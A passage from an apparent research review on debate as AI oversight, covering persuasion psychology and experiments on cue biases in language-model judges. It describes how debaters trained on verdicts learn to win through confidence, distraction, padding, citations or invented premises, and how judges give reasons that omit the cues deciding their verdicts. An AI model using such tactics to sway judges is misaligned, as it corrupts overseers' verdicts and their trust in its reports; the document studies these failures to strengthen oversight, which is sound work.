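The result implies that distracting the judge helps a debater with a weak case and hurts one with a strong case. In the previous section's model, lowering w likewise raised the false side's chance of winning. If false answers generally have worse arguments, training will reward distraction mainly when the debater is defending a false answer. But a debater that can't tell whether its answer is false may learn to distract in every debate.

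A speaker's wording can also distract people from an argument. Simply Psychology gives the example of expert testimony so full of jargon that jurors can't follow it and rely on the witness's credentials or confidence instead. Petty and colleagues mention an experiment in which rhetorical questions made listeners think more about a message when they had little stake in it, but disrupted their thinking when they had a large one. The same stylistic device may therefore help an inattentive judge but hinder one who is already paying attention.

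People's ability to weigh arguments also depends on what they already know. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) compared people who could recall relevant information with people who could recall little. All of them disagreed with the message at first. The better informed apparently used what they knew to criticise it and hardly changed their opinions, while the less informed were more likely to move towards its position.

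This supports the idea that judges need knowledge to evaluate arguments. But a well-informed person who starts out wrong can use the same knowledge to reject a good argument, so resisting a message doesn't show that someone judged it correctly. Judges in debate also usually know less than the debaters.

### Careful readers who follow the source

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) tested how motivated people respond to an ambiguous message. They varied the importance of the task, the credibility of the source, and whether the message was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous.

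People who considered the task unimportant went by the source alone. Neither the strength of the arguments nor their ambiguity made any difference. Among people who considered the task important, the result depended on the message:

- When clear arguments contradicted what the source's credibility suggested, as when a credible source made a weak case, only the arguments affected their attitudes.
- When clear arguments fitted the source's credibility, both had an effect, independently of each other.
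- When the arguments were ambiguous, both again had an effect, but the source worked partly by changing what readers thought about the arguments. A credible source made their thoughts about the same text more favourable.

Readers in the last case might honestly report that the arguments persuaded them, because they had thought about the content and their thoughts favoured the conclusion. Asking judges to write out their reasons might not expose the source's influence, because they would cite the arguments and not the source.

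Bohner, Chaiken and Hunyadi (1994) found a related effect in *The role of mood and message ambiguity*. They put students in a happy or sad mood, then had them all read a message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students' attitudes more than the happy students', and it biased the sad students' thoughts about the message. Bohner and colleagues describe this as a preliminary test.

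Ambiguity is a particular problem for debate. A dispute over a calculation can be settled by finding a step that is plainly right or wrong, but a dispute over the best research plan or the fairest summary often can't. Open-ended questions like these are among those where developers most need judges, but the 1994 experiment suggests they are also where a judge's effort protects least against superficial cues. The opposing debater can help by turning a vague point into a checkable one, when the question allows it.

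### Replications and pooled results

Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects to test whether argument quality matters more when people think more. According to Simply Psychology, it broadly confirmed this prediction, but most of the classic evidence comes from brief laboratory studies with students. A meta-analysis can show that a pattern recurs across experiments, but it has any weakness they share, such as a flawed definition of a strong argument. It also overstates an effect if researchers published successes more often than failures.

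Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983 that argument quality had more influence on people high in *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding thought, than on people low in it. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a joint project on ten known effects, tried to replicate this result with 20 university participant pools and an online sample. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The 2,365 laboratory participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their responses. The link between this difference and need for cognition was not reliably different from zero.

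Petty and Cacioppo replied that features of the new procedure could explain the failure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of these features and found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue more generally that a replication is hard to interpret if its measures may work differently in the new setting. They want replicators to test competing explanations, as reviewers often expect of original studies.

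Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people and confirmed only part of Luttrell, Petty and Xu's result. The revised procedure did produce the link between need for cognition and argument quality (p < 0.001). But the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated (f² = 0.025), so the link explained at most about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. The revised procedure also did not perform reliably better than the Many Labs 3 one (p = 0.135), so the changes may not have made the difference.

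In an experiment with 145 participants, like the exam study, an interaction of that size (f² = 0.025) would reach significance slightly less than half the time, and the significant results would tend to overestimate it. However, the replications did not repeat the exam study itself, and a personality trait may affect thinking less than a direct stake does. Most plausibly, motivation does increase attention to arguments, as the pooled results suggest, but the classic experiments probably overestimate how much. Choosing judges who enjoy thinking would increase that attention only a little.

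### What made the strong arguments strong

Petty and colleagues used a pretest to choose their arguments. They took the strong arguments from a pool that had mostly elicited favourable thoughts, and the weak ones from a pool that had mostly elicited counterarguments. Later studies often used the same method. It could be criticised as circular, because the experiments find that strong arguments persuade people who think about them, which is how strong arguments were defined.

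*The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* argues that this research generally treats argument quality as a convenient tool rather than a meaningful concept, and bases it on pretests or the researchers' own interpretations. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that argument quality in this research mixes what they call argument strength and argument valence. In the theories they draw on, strength is how likely a claimed consequence seems, and valence is how much people would like it. "The exam will raise the value of your degree" may do better in a pretest than "the exam will raise the library's printing costs" because students prefer the first consequence, even if the second is better supported. On a factual question, people's preference for an answer is not evidence that it is correct.

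The usual reply is that the definition suits the purpose. Petty and Cacioppo knew that they were defining argument quality empirically, and they put off the question of what makes an argument persuasive. To detect whether people were thinking, they needed two messages that would have different effects on anyone who thought about them. Their prediction could also have failed, because students with a stake might have responded to the two versions just as students without one did. So the experiments do support a conclusion about when people respond to content.

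This is a good defence of the theory of persuasion, but it isn't enough for debate. Let s be how good an argument seems to someone who thinks about it, and q, as before, how well it supports its conclusion. The experiments show that motivation and ability make people more sensitive to s, but debate needs judges who are sensitive to q. More effort brings verdicts closer to the truth only to the extent that s tracks q, and training on verdicts rewards a debater for raising s by any means available.

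In the exam study, the more persuasive arguments were probably also the better ones, since most people would accept that a friend's career is poor evidence about an exam. But the students couldn't check whether scores had really risen at other universities. A strong argument based on an invented statistic would have worked just as well, and careful listeners would have been more likely than careless ones to believe it. Careful reading can help people spot a bad inference in the text, but they need access to the facts to detect a fabricated premise.

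One way to close the gap is to define argument quality independently of what persuades people. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments (2002)* considers a method by Schellens and Verhoeven that sorts arguments into types and attaches critical questions to each. For example, an argument from explanation has the form "A generally explains B; B is the case; so probably A", and one of its critical questions is whether there are reasons to doubt B. An argument is strong if these questions can be answered satisfactorily, regardless of what an audience thinks of it. Debate researchers can avoid the problem by choosing debate questions with known answers.

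### One process or two

Kruglanski and Thompson went further in their 1999 objection. They argued that cues and arguments are the same kind of evidence and that people reason from both by if-then rules, a view they called the *unimodel*. On this view, the classic experiments seemed to find two processes because the arguments were long and complicated and the cues were short and simple, so people with little motivation used whichever was easier.

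The unimodel predicts that a cue that takes effort to understand should influence mainly people who think hard. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that a speaker's résumé has this effect when it runs to several pages. They also argue that earlier experimenters made the cues less relevant to the issue than the arguments, and that the difference between the two routes tends to disappear when cues and arguments are equally relevant and equally difficult.

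Supporters of the elaboration likelihood model reply that the same piece of information can play different roles. A tired patient may trust a doctor because of the title, while a patient facing major surgery may investigate the same doctor's training in detail. The model has never required facts about a speaker to always be cues. This answers the résumé example, but a theory that lets any feature play several roles can explain almost any result after the fact. The problem is worse when experimenters don't measure thinking separately but infer it from the effect of argument quality, which is the effect they set out to explain. Recording people's thoughts about the message, as Bohner and colleagues did, gives a more independent check.

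On debate, the two sides agree more than they disagree. Both expect complicated evidence to have little influence on a judge who lacks motivation or ability. The unimodel adds that excellent evidence can strongly influence such a judge if it is simple. In the prime formula example, even a fairly lazy judge could use "n = 40 gives 41 × 41", because it takes only a few seconds to check. A debater who needs two pages to explain a flaw is at a disadvantage against one who dismisses it briefly and confidently. On this view, protecting the truth depends partly on the honest debater's ability to make the decisive point easy to follow, and the judge's effort matters most when no easy version exists.

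### Conditions for careful judging

The experiments support the view that people give arguments more weight than cues when they have a reason to care about the verdict, have the time and knowledge to follow the arguments, read material that is not ambiguous, and are not already committed to an answer. The evidence is most extensive for motivation, though the size of its effect is in doubt. Fewer experiments support the condition about ambiguity.

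The advice to give judges a stake needs qualifying, because caring about a question out of prior commitment can make someone a worse judge of it. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled earlier experiments and distinguished between kinds of involvement. When an issue affected people's practical outcomes, as the exam did, higher involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, weak ones less persuasive. When an issue touched people's enduring values, higher involvement made them harder to persuade in general.

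*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, proposes that even a practical stake in an issue leads to unbiased thinking only in people who have few existing ideas about the topic, and reports some support from two experiments. *Biased Systematic Processing (2016)* reviews research finding that in politics, well-informed citizens look for evidence that confirms their views and attack arguments against them. The same knowledge that can help judges find a real flaw can also help committed judges find fault with any argument they dislike.

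These conditions conflict when someone has to choose judges. Experts are the most able to follow an argument, but they are also the most likely to have already made up their minds. Newcomers have no position to defend but may have to rely on which debater sounds competent. Paying judges for correct verdicts avoids part of the conflict, because it motivates them to be right without making them prefer either answer. But payment doesn't give judges knowledge they lack, and they can only be paid this way on questions whose answers eventually become known.

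## How confidence, length, authority and fluency affect human judgment

Trusting the debater who sounds more competent is often sensible, because people who know a subject tend to speak about it with more confidence, have more to say and name better sources. Researchers have closely studied four such cues: confidence, length, authority and fluency. Each usually carries some information, but it can mislead judges who still trust it in situations where it no longer does.

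### Confidence

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether confidence reflects knowledge. Participants matched a police-style composite picture to one of nine photographs. In a pilot study, people given a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time and were 71% confident when they did. People given a poor likeness nearly always picked a wrong face and were only 38% confident in it. In the first of three experiments, one member of each pair had the good likeness and the other had the poor one. The better-informed partner's confidence helped both settle on the right face. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces.

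The partners shared an interest in being right, and Pulford and colleagues limit their claim to such cases. Their counterexample is a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years. A debater rewarded for winning is more like the dealer.

People can withdraw their trust when confidence proves misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurts a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. They found a certain witness more believable than an unsure one, but less believable if the witness had made a mistake about when a thief left a room. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses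 who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more believable until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, after which they found the unsure witness more believable.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people presume confidence is a valid sign of knowledge until they learn a speaker's *calibration*, or how well the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Using calibration this way seems to take some skill, since in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children aged five and six did not.

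However, a judge needs to find out that the speaker was wrong. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied how easy this was. In the study, 377 people guessed the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, earning lottery tickets for accuracy. After a first guess, each person received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right all five times or wrong all five times. The experimenters set confidence and accuracy independently, so confidence did not predict accuracy.

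The measure of persuasion was how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice:

- When people learned for free after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones. Confidence made no reliable difference.
- When they learned nothing, they moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% towards unsure ones. Accuracy made no difference.
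- When this feedback cost one lottery ticket, they moved 77% of the way towards confident advisers and 54% towards unsure ones.

In the last condition, 53% of people with an unsure adviser paid for feedback at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. So confidence both persuaded people and made them less likely to check. In the earlier model, a confident tone may lower w, the judge's sensitivity to quality, as well as working through v, the sensitivity to cues.

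An opponent in a debate can give this kind of feedback by pointing out a confident error. But in the experiment, the feedback came from the experimenters, whom nobody had reason to doubt. A debate judge hears about the error from an opponent who gains by alleging one, so the feedback works only if the judge can confirm the error.

### Length

Writing a long explanation used to take time and usually required having something to say. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. They showed 179 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. For each answer, they prepared three versions of the explanation: a long one (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words),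 and one that only stated how sure the model was (about 9 words).

People had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and still more in answers with long explanations. The Bayes factor for the difference between short and long explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not.

Long explanations raised readers' trust in both right and wrong answers. To test whether they also helped readers tell the two apart, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Readers of long explanations scored 0.54 and readers of the bare statement 0.57, with moderate evidence that the true difference was zero.

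The result is limited because the participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A specialist might have found real evidence in the longer explanations, although participants who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better than the rest. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) were also far weaker than current ones. A stronger model may include more checkable content in an explanation of the same length, or make mistakes that are harder to spot.

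The models did have useful information about their own reliability, since the probabilities they assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched those probabilities, readers were better at recognising wrong answers, which longer explanations had not helped them do. The accurate wording didn't help readers find the right answer themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful one.

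A word limit is the simplest way to stop one speaker from gaining an advantage through length. Readers' preference for longer answers also depends on the question. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing two anonymous AI answers based on web searches. Longer answers tended to win, but the association was less than half as strong when the user only wanted a fact looked up.

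### Authority

Two copies of the same model have the same credentials, unlike the commission and the school class in the 1981 exam experiment, but either copy can make its argument seem more authoritative by citing sources.

Miroyan and colleagues studied the citations in about 800 of their conversations. They had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then related the counts to users' votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which, like the model of debate above, adds up differences between two answers in log-odds. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two otherwise equal answers, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale therefore goes with a 57% chance of winning for either type of citation. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so users apparently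 didn't penalise answers for them.

These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to people for other reasons. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem with an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people chose whether to check, and those who were already suspicious may have been more likely to.

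Citations are valuable because readers can check them, so they lose much of their value when nobody does. Automatic checks solve only part of this problem. Arnesen and colleagues marked genuine quotations, which deals with invented evidence, but the Search Arena votes suggest that people also give credit for real sources that are irrelevant to the claim.

*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 studies, with 4,502 participants in total, in which the same kind of message came from either a credible or a non-credible source. Credible sources were more persuasive by 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message, and by 0.21 at a second measurement about two weeks later on average.

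| Audience | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Kumkale and colleagues averaged only studies in which audiences noticed and accepted the source's credibility. A judge facing an unfamiliar technical question is most like the people in the first row, where the effect is largest. The later decline matters little here because a debater's reward depends on the immediate verdict. Among people without a prior opinion, the immediate effect was smaller for those with high knowledge (0.46 instead of 0.75). It was smaller still among people with a prior opinion, but such an opinion can also make a judge less open to good arguments.

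### Fluency

Fluency is the ease with which people take in a statement. The best evidence on how it affects belief comes from repetition, which makes a statement easier to process without adding evidence for it. People rate statements they have seen or heard before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne et al., 2010) pooled 51 studies, mostly of trivia statements, and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation.

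Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct fact. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, tested this with statements such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants read some of the statements, later rated the truth of these and new ones, and then took a test of what they knew. Repetition raised the ratings even of statements that contradicted facts they could give correctly on the test. Participants did not always use what they knew, so a familiar falsehood seemed less false to them, though they did not necessarily come to believe it.

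In daily life, familiarity is a reasonable guide to whether a claim is true. A fact can be misstated in many ways but has only one correct version, so the version a person has heard most often is usually true. Familiarity is no longer a good guide when all the repetition comes from one interested party, such as a debater who makes the same accusation in every speech.

*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier et al., 2020) found that repeating a statement did not make it seem truer to people who had judged its accuracy when they first read it, provided they had the relevant knowledge. Debate judges are already looking for the truth, so they may be less vulnerable to repetition than people who read trivia casually. But they often lack the knowledge that this protection requires.

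Polished prose is a different kind of fluency from repetition, so the experiments on repetition can be extended to it only cautiously. *Scientific American's What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes a hypothetical doctor who has never seen a body but has read millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations have the right vocabulary and cadence, and they persuade the patient until the patient learns where they come from. The example isn't evidence, but it illustrates how language models have changed what fluency indicates. People usually master a field's language by working in it for years, whereas a language model can write in that style about a claim it has just made up.

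### How training makes a cue useless

A cue helps a judge as long as speakers who are right display it more often than speakers who are wrong. They may do so because knowledge produces the cue, as with confidence, or because the cue is hard to fake, as with a credential. Training debaters on judges' verdicts weakens both connections. A language model can easily produce a confident tone, extra paragraphs, citations or fluent sentences, and can do so equally well for either side.

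Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of speeches for the right answer sound confident, compared with 40% of speeches for the wrong one. A judge who can assess only confidence picks the confident speaker when there is just one, and otherwise tosses a coin. Only the right side sounds confident in 48% of debates, and only the wrong side in 8%, so the judge is right 70% of the time. But this rule rewards debaters for sounding confident on either side, so after enough training nearly every speech sounds confident and the judge is right about 50% of the time. The cues cancel out, as in the earlier model, but the judge loses the 20 percentage points of accuracy that the cue used to provide.

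Most of the change comes from debaters arguing for the wrong answer. The share of their speeches that are confident rises by about 60 percentage points, compared with only 20 for debaters arguing for the right answer, because the latter were already using confidence as a cue. A debater that admits a real doubt now does badly, since the judge still treats hesitation as a sign of being wrong.

People competing to sell advice can start to express more confidence within minutes. The blog post *do we prefer confidence or expertise (2011)* describes an experiment by Don Moore in which volunteers earned money for guessing weights from photographs and could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. Confident advisers found more buyers, and over eight rounds the advisers gave more and more precise answers. Buyers tended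 to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The advisers' answers did not become increasingly precise when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. Debate relies on competition between speakers to expose errors, but that competition may also make speakers exaggerate cues such as confidence more quickly. A debate judge, unlike these buyers, can read the arguments before choosing.

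A cue can lose its value even if nobody means to deceive. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe an investigating officer who tells a hesitant eyewitness that they identified the right person. The witness is more confident when next asked, and the jury sees only this later confidence, which is honest but inflated.

Some signals stay reliable under this pressure because they are much harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one, such as a counterexample that the judge can check by multiplication. Expressed confidence could become another if debaters were penalized more for confident errors than for hesitant ones, much as the witnesses were. That penalty depends on someone discovering the error and remembering who made it. A judge model that keeps no memory between debates can apply it only if the error is discovered during the same debate. And when the experimenter assigns the sides,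 a debater's tone can't show what it believes, because it must defend its answer either way.

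## Tests of cue bias in language-model judges

A language-model judge is much easier to test than a person. A researcher can show it the same two answers thousands of times, with and without a citation or a few redundant sentences, with no memory carried between trials. Such tests roughly estimate v, the judge's sensitivity to cues, but only for the cues the researcher thinks to test.

### Counting changed verdicts

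The usual test keeps the content of two answers fixed, adds a cue to one of them or swaps a cue between them, and counts how many verdicts change. A judge that ignores the cue should give the same verdicts.

However, language models also change their verdicts when they see exactly the same prompt again. Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases three times, twice without a cue and once with it. The figures are invented:

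| Judge | Verdicts changed on repetition | Verdicts changed with the cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 15 | 17 | 2 |

Judge B changes almost twice as many verdicts as Judge A when the cue appears, but the cue affects A more, because B would have changed most of those verdicts without the cue.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the *excess* and use it as their measure of bias. It errs on the low side, because a verdict that the cue and chance both change ends up where it started. If the cue alone would change a share q of the verdicts and chance independently changes a share r, the excess is

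q(1 − 2r).

In the paper's example, the cue changes 20 of 100 verdicts and 10 change by chance. The researcher sees 26 changes with the cue and 10 on repetition alone, so subtracting gives an estimate of 16 changes caused by the cue instead of the true 20.

Correcting for verdicts that change by chance can reverse a comparison. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary language-model judges with *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. By raw counts, the median typed model looked more robust than the median language model of 2026 in eight of eleven tests. After the correction, it looked more robust in only three, because typed models hardly ever change a verdict by chance.

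Test results also depend on which answer carries the cue. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for confidence bias by wording wrong answers assertively and right answers hesitantly. A judge that favours confidence will do badly on this test, but one that distrusts confidence will do well, and its bias will look like good judgment unless the test also includes right answers worded confidently. Lukassen and colleagues therefore add citations and padding to the better answer as well as to the worse one.

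### Citations and padding

Lukassen and colleagues took most of their twelve tests from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. Their language-model judges were two models used with CALM in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers.

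Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2026 median is no better than GPT-4o's result, but the biases are different. Swapping the order of the answers changed 21 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-4o and at most 6 for any 2026 judge. Citations and padding on the better answer affect the newer judges more strongly, making them less likely to choose it. The table shows how often judges chose the better answer.

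| Judge | Citation test: no cue | Cited worse answer | Cited better answer | Padding test: no cue | Padded worse answer | Padded better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Median 2026 judge | 67% | 89% | 31% | 97% | 98% | 85% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with citations, so a citation on the worse answer misled it. All five 2026 judges favoured answers without citations. At the median, a citation changed 12 of 100 verdicts beyond chance when it was on the worse answer and 29 when it was on the better one. The judges did worse than random guessing when the better answer had the citation. Their improvement from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had it does not show skill, because they were reacting to the citation and not to the quality of the answers.

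Padding had a smaller effect. Padding the worse answer changed about 1 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, and padding the better one changed about 14. The 2026 judges again became less likely to choose the padded answer, but GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers.

Not all of this is clearly bias. A language model invented the citations, and some were absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela in an answer about a bird leaving its nest, so it may be sensible to distrust an answer that contains one. In the padding test, both answers were correct and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent, so a judge that stopped preferring it after it was padded with redundant phrases had not accepted a falsehood. The same doubt applies to the largest effect in the study. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 30%, but an angry or fearful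 explanation may also be less clear.

In terms of the earlier model, the newer judges have a negative v for padding and invented citations, so training against them would teach debaters on both sides to leave these out. Leaving out invented citations would do no harm, but a judge that also distrusts genuine references would teach debaters not to cite real evidence. Lukassen and colleagues used no real citations, so whether the newer judges distrust them too remains an open question.

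Other tests of length give different results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias towards longer answers in 21 judges (the largest value was 0.010), but it used only one set of instructions and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. Three judges favoured answers with added filler (by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale), Claude slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a particular judge has a length bias, or that any bias it has favours longer answers.

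Counting changed verdicts also misses smaller shifts in a judge's probability, which can be measured in the typed models because they return probabilities. When the cue was a citation, a claimed majority, an emotional tone or a change of order, the median typed model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. In the training loop of Kenton and colleagues, the reward is the share of eight votes that are favourable, so a cue that turns five favourable votes into six raises the reward without changing the majority.

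### Reasons that leave out the cue

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether judges mention the cues that influence them. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Labels in the prompt described who had written each text (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when it was written (1950 or 2025). They then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

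GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% of the time when it had the older one, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4. Labelling a factual answer as an expert's instead of an unknown source's shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, while calling its author human shifted them by 7.

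These figures are net differences, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A shift of 30 points means at least 30 of 100 verdicts changed. The smallest shifts, of 3 or 4 points, may reflect only three or four changed verdicts, so they are weak evidence.

A judge could defend using some of these labels, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. But no label appeared in the stated reasons, which were about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

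*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges again almost never mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku was one of these, although its verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points towards the newer date. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B were partial exceptions. On factual questions they mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories they mentioned it in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their verdicts each shifted by about 30 points.

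Judges can also mention labels that have little effect on their verdicts. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but these labels shifted their verdicts by only 0 and 3 points, respectively. A researcher who relied on the stated reasons would have inferred bias in these cases, and would have missed most of the bias in cases where labels had a large effect.

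All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges from 2026 and found them less sensitive to similar labels. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond those expected by chance, as did claiming that most people preferred that answer. In one verdict printed in the paper, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed majority and wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy. Over the whole test, however, such claims moved that judge's verdicts 8 points towards the answer said to be preferred.

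*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that a cue can also change a judge's explanation when the verdict stays the same. The cue was padding added to one of two candidate answers, and the paper compared the explanations that five models gave with and without it. With the standard prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations used rhetoric that matched the cue.

A written rationale is therefore weak evidence of elaboration. A judge can discuss accuracy and completeness, as a careful reader would, without revealing what decided its verdict. Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment raised a similar problem with people, whose thoughts about an ambiguous message became more favourable when they trusted its source. Both label studies made the problem worse by asking for the choice before the reason, so the reason was probably a justification of a decision already made. Reasoning written before the verdict could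 affect it, but whether this reduces these biases would need to be tested separately.

### Accepting more of everything

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have become more lenient. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes these two changes. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for right answers than for wrong ones. The judge accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*. A judge becomes more lenient when its criterion drops, which leads it to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. It loses *discriminability* when its impressions of right and wrong answers become more alike.

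Let R₁ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R₂ the share of right answers that it rejects. Discriminability and criterion are then

d′ = z(R₁) − z(R₂)

c = ½[z(R₁) + z(R₂)],

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily.

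Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied this to 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. The judges could see the image, which should settle the question, but had no reference answer. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 right answers. The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had produced the answer, and arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques. The averages were as follows.

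| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Without an explanation, these averages give a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46. With a plain justification, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges became more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had lost all ability to tell them apart while c stayed the same, they would have rejected about 32% of both right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge separately and found the same pattern. On average, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, and the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

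In the earlier model of consultancy, a lower criterion corresponds to a larger cue term vc, and lower discriminability corresponds to a lower w. On average, a plain justification narrows the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers only from 19 to 17 percentage points, so a training reward based on these verdicts would still favour being right. But it would also favour attaching a plausible explanation to any answer, right or wrong, because doing so raises acceptance by 11 to 13 points.

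This change had little effect on overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers. The damage is clearer from Zhou's identity. Of the 180 answers, 84 were right, and the share that the judges accepted exceeded the share that were right by about 20 points without explanations and 32 points with plain ones. A developer who used the judges' acceptance rate to measure the answering model's accuracy would overestimate it by those amounts.

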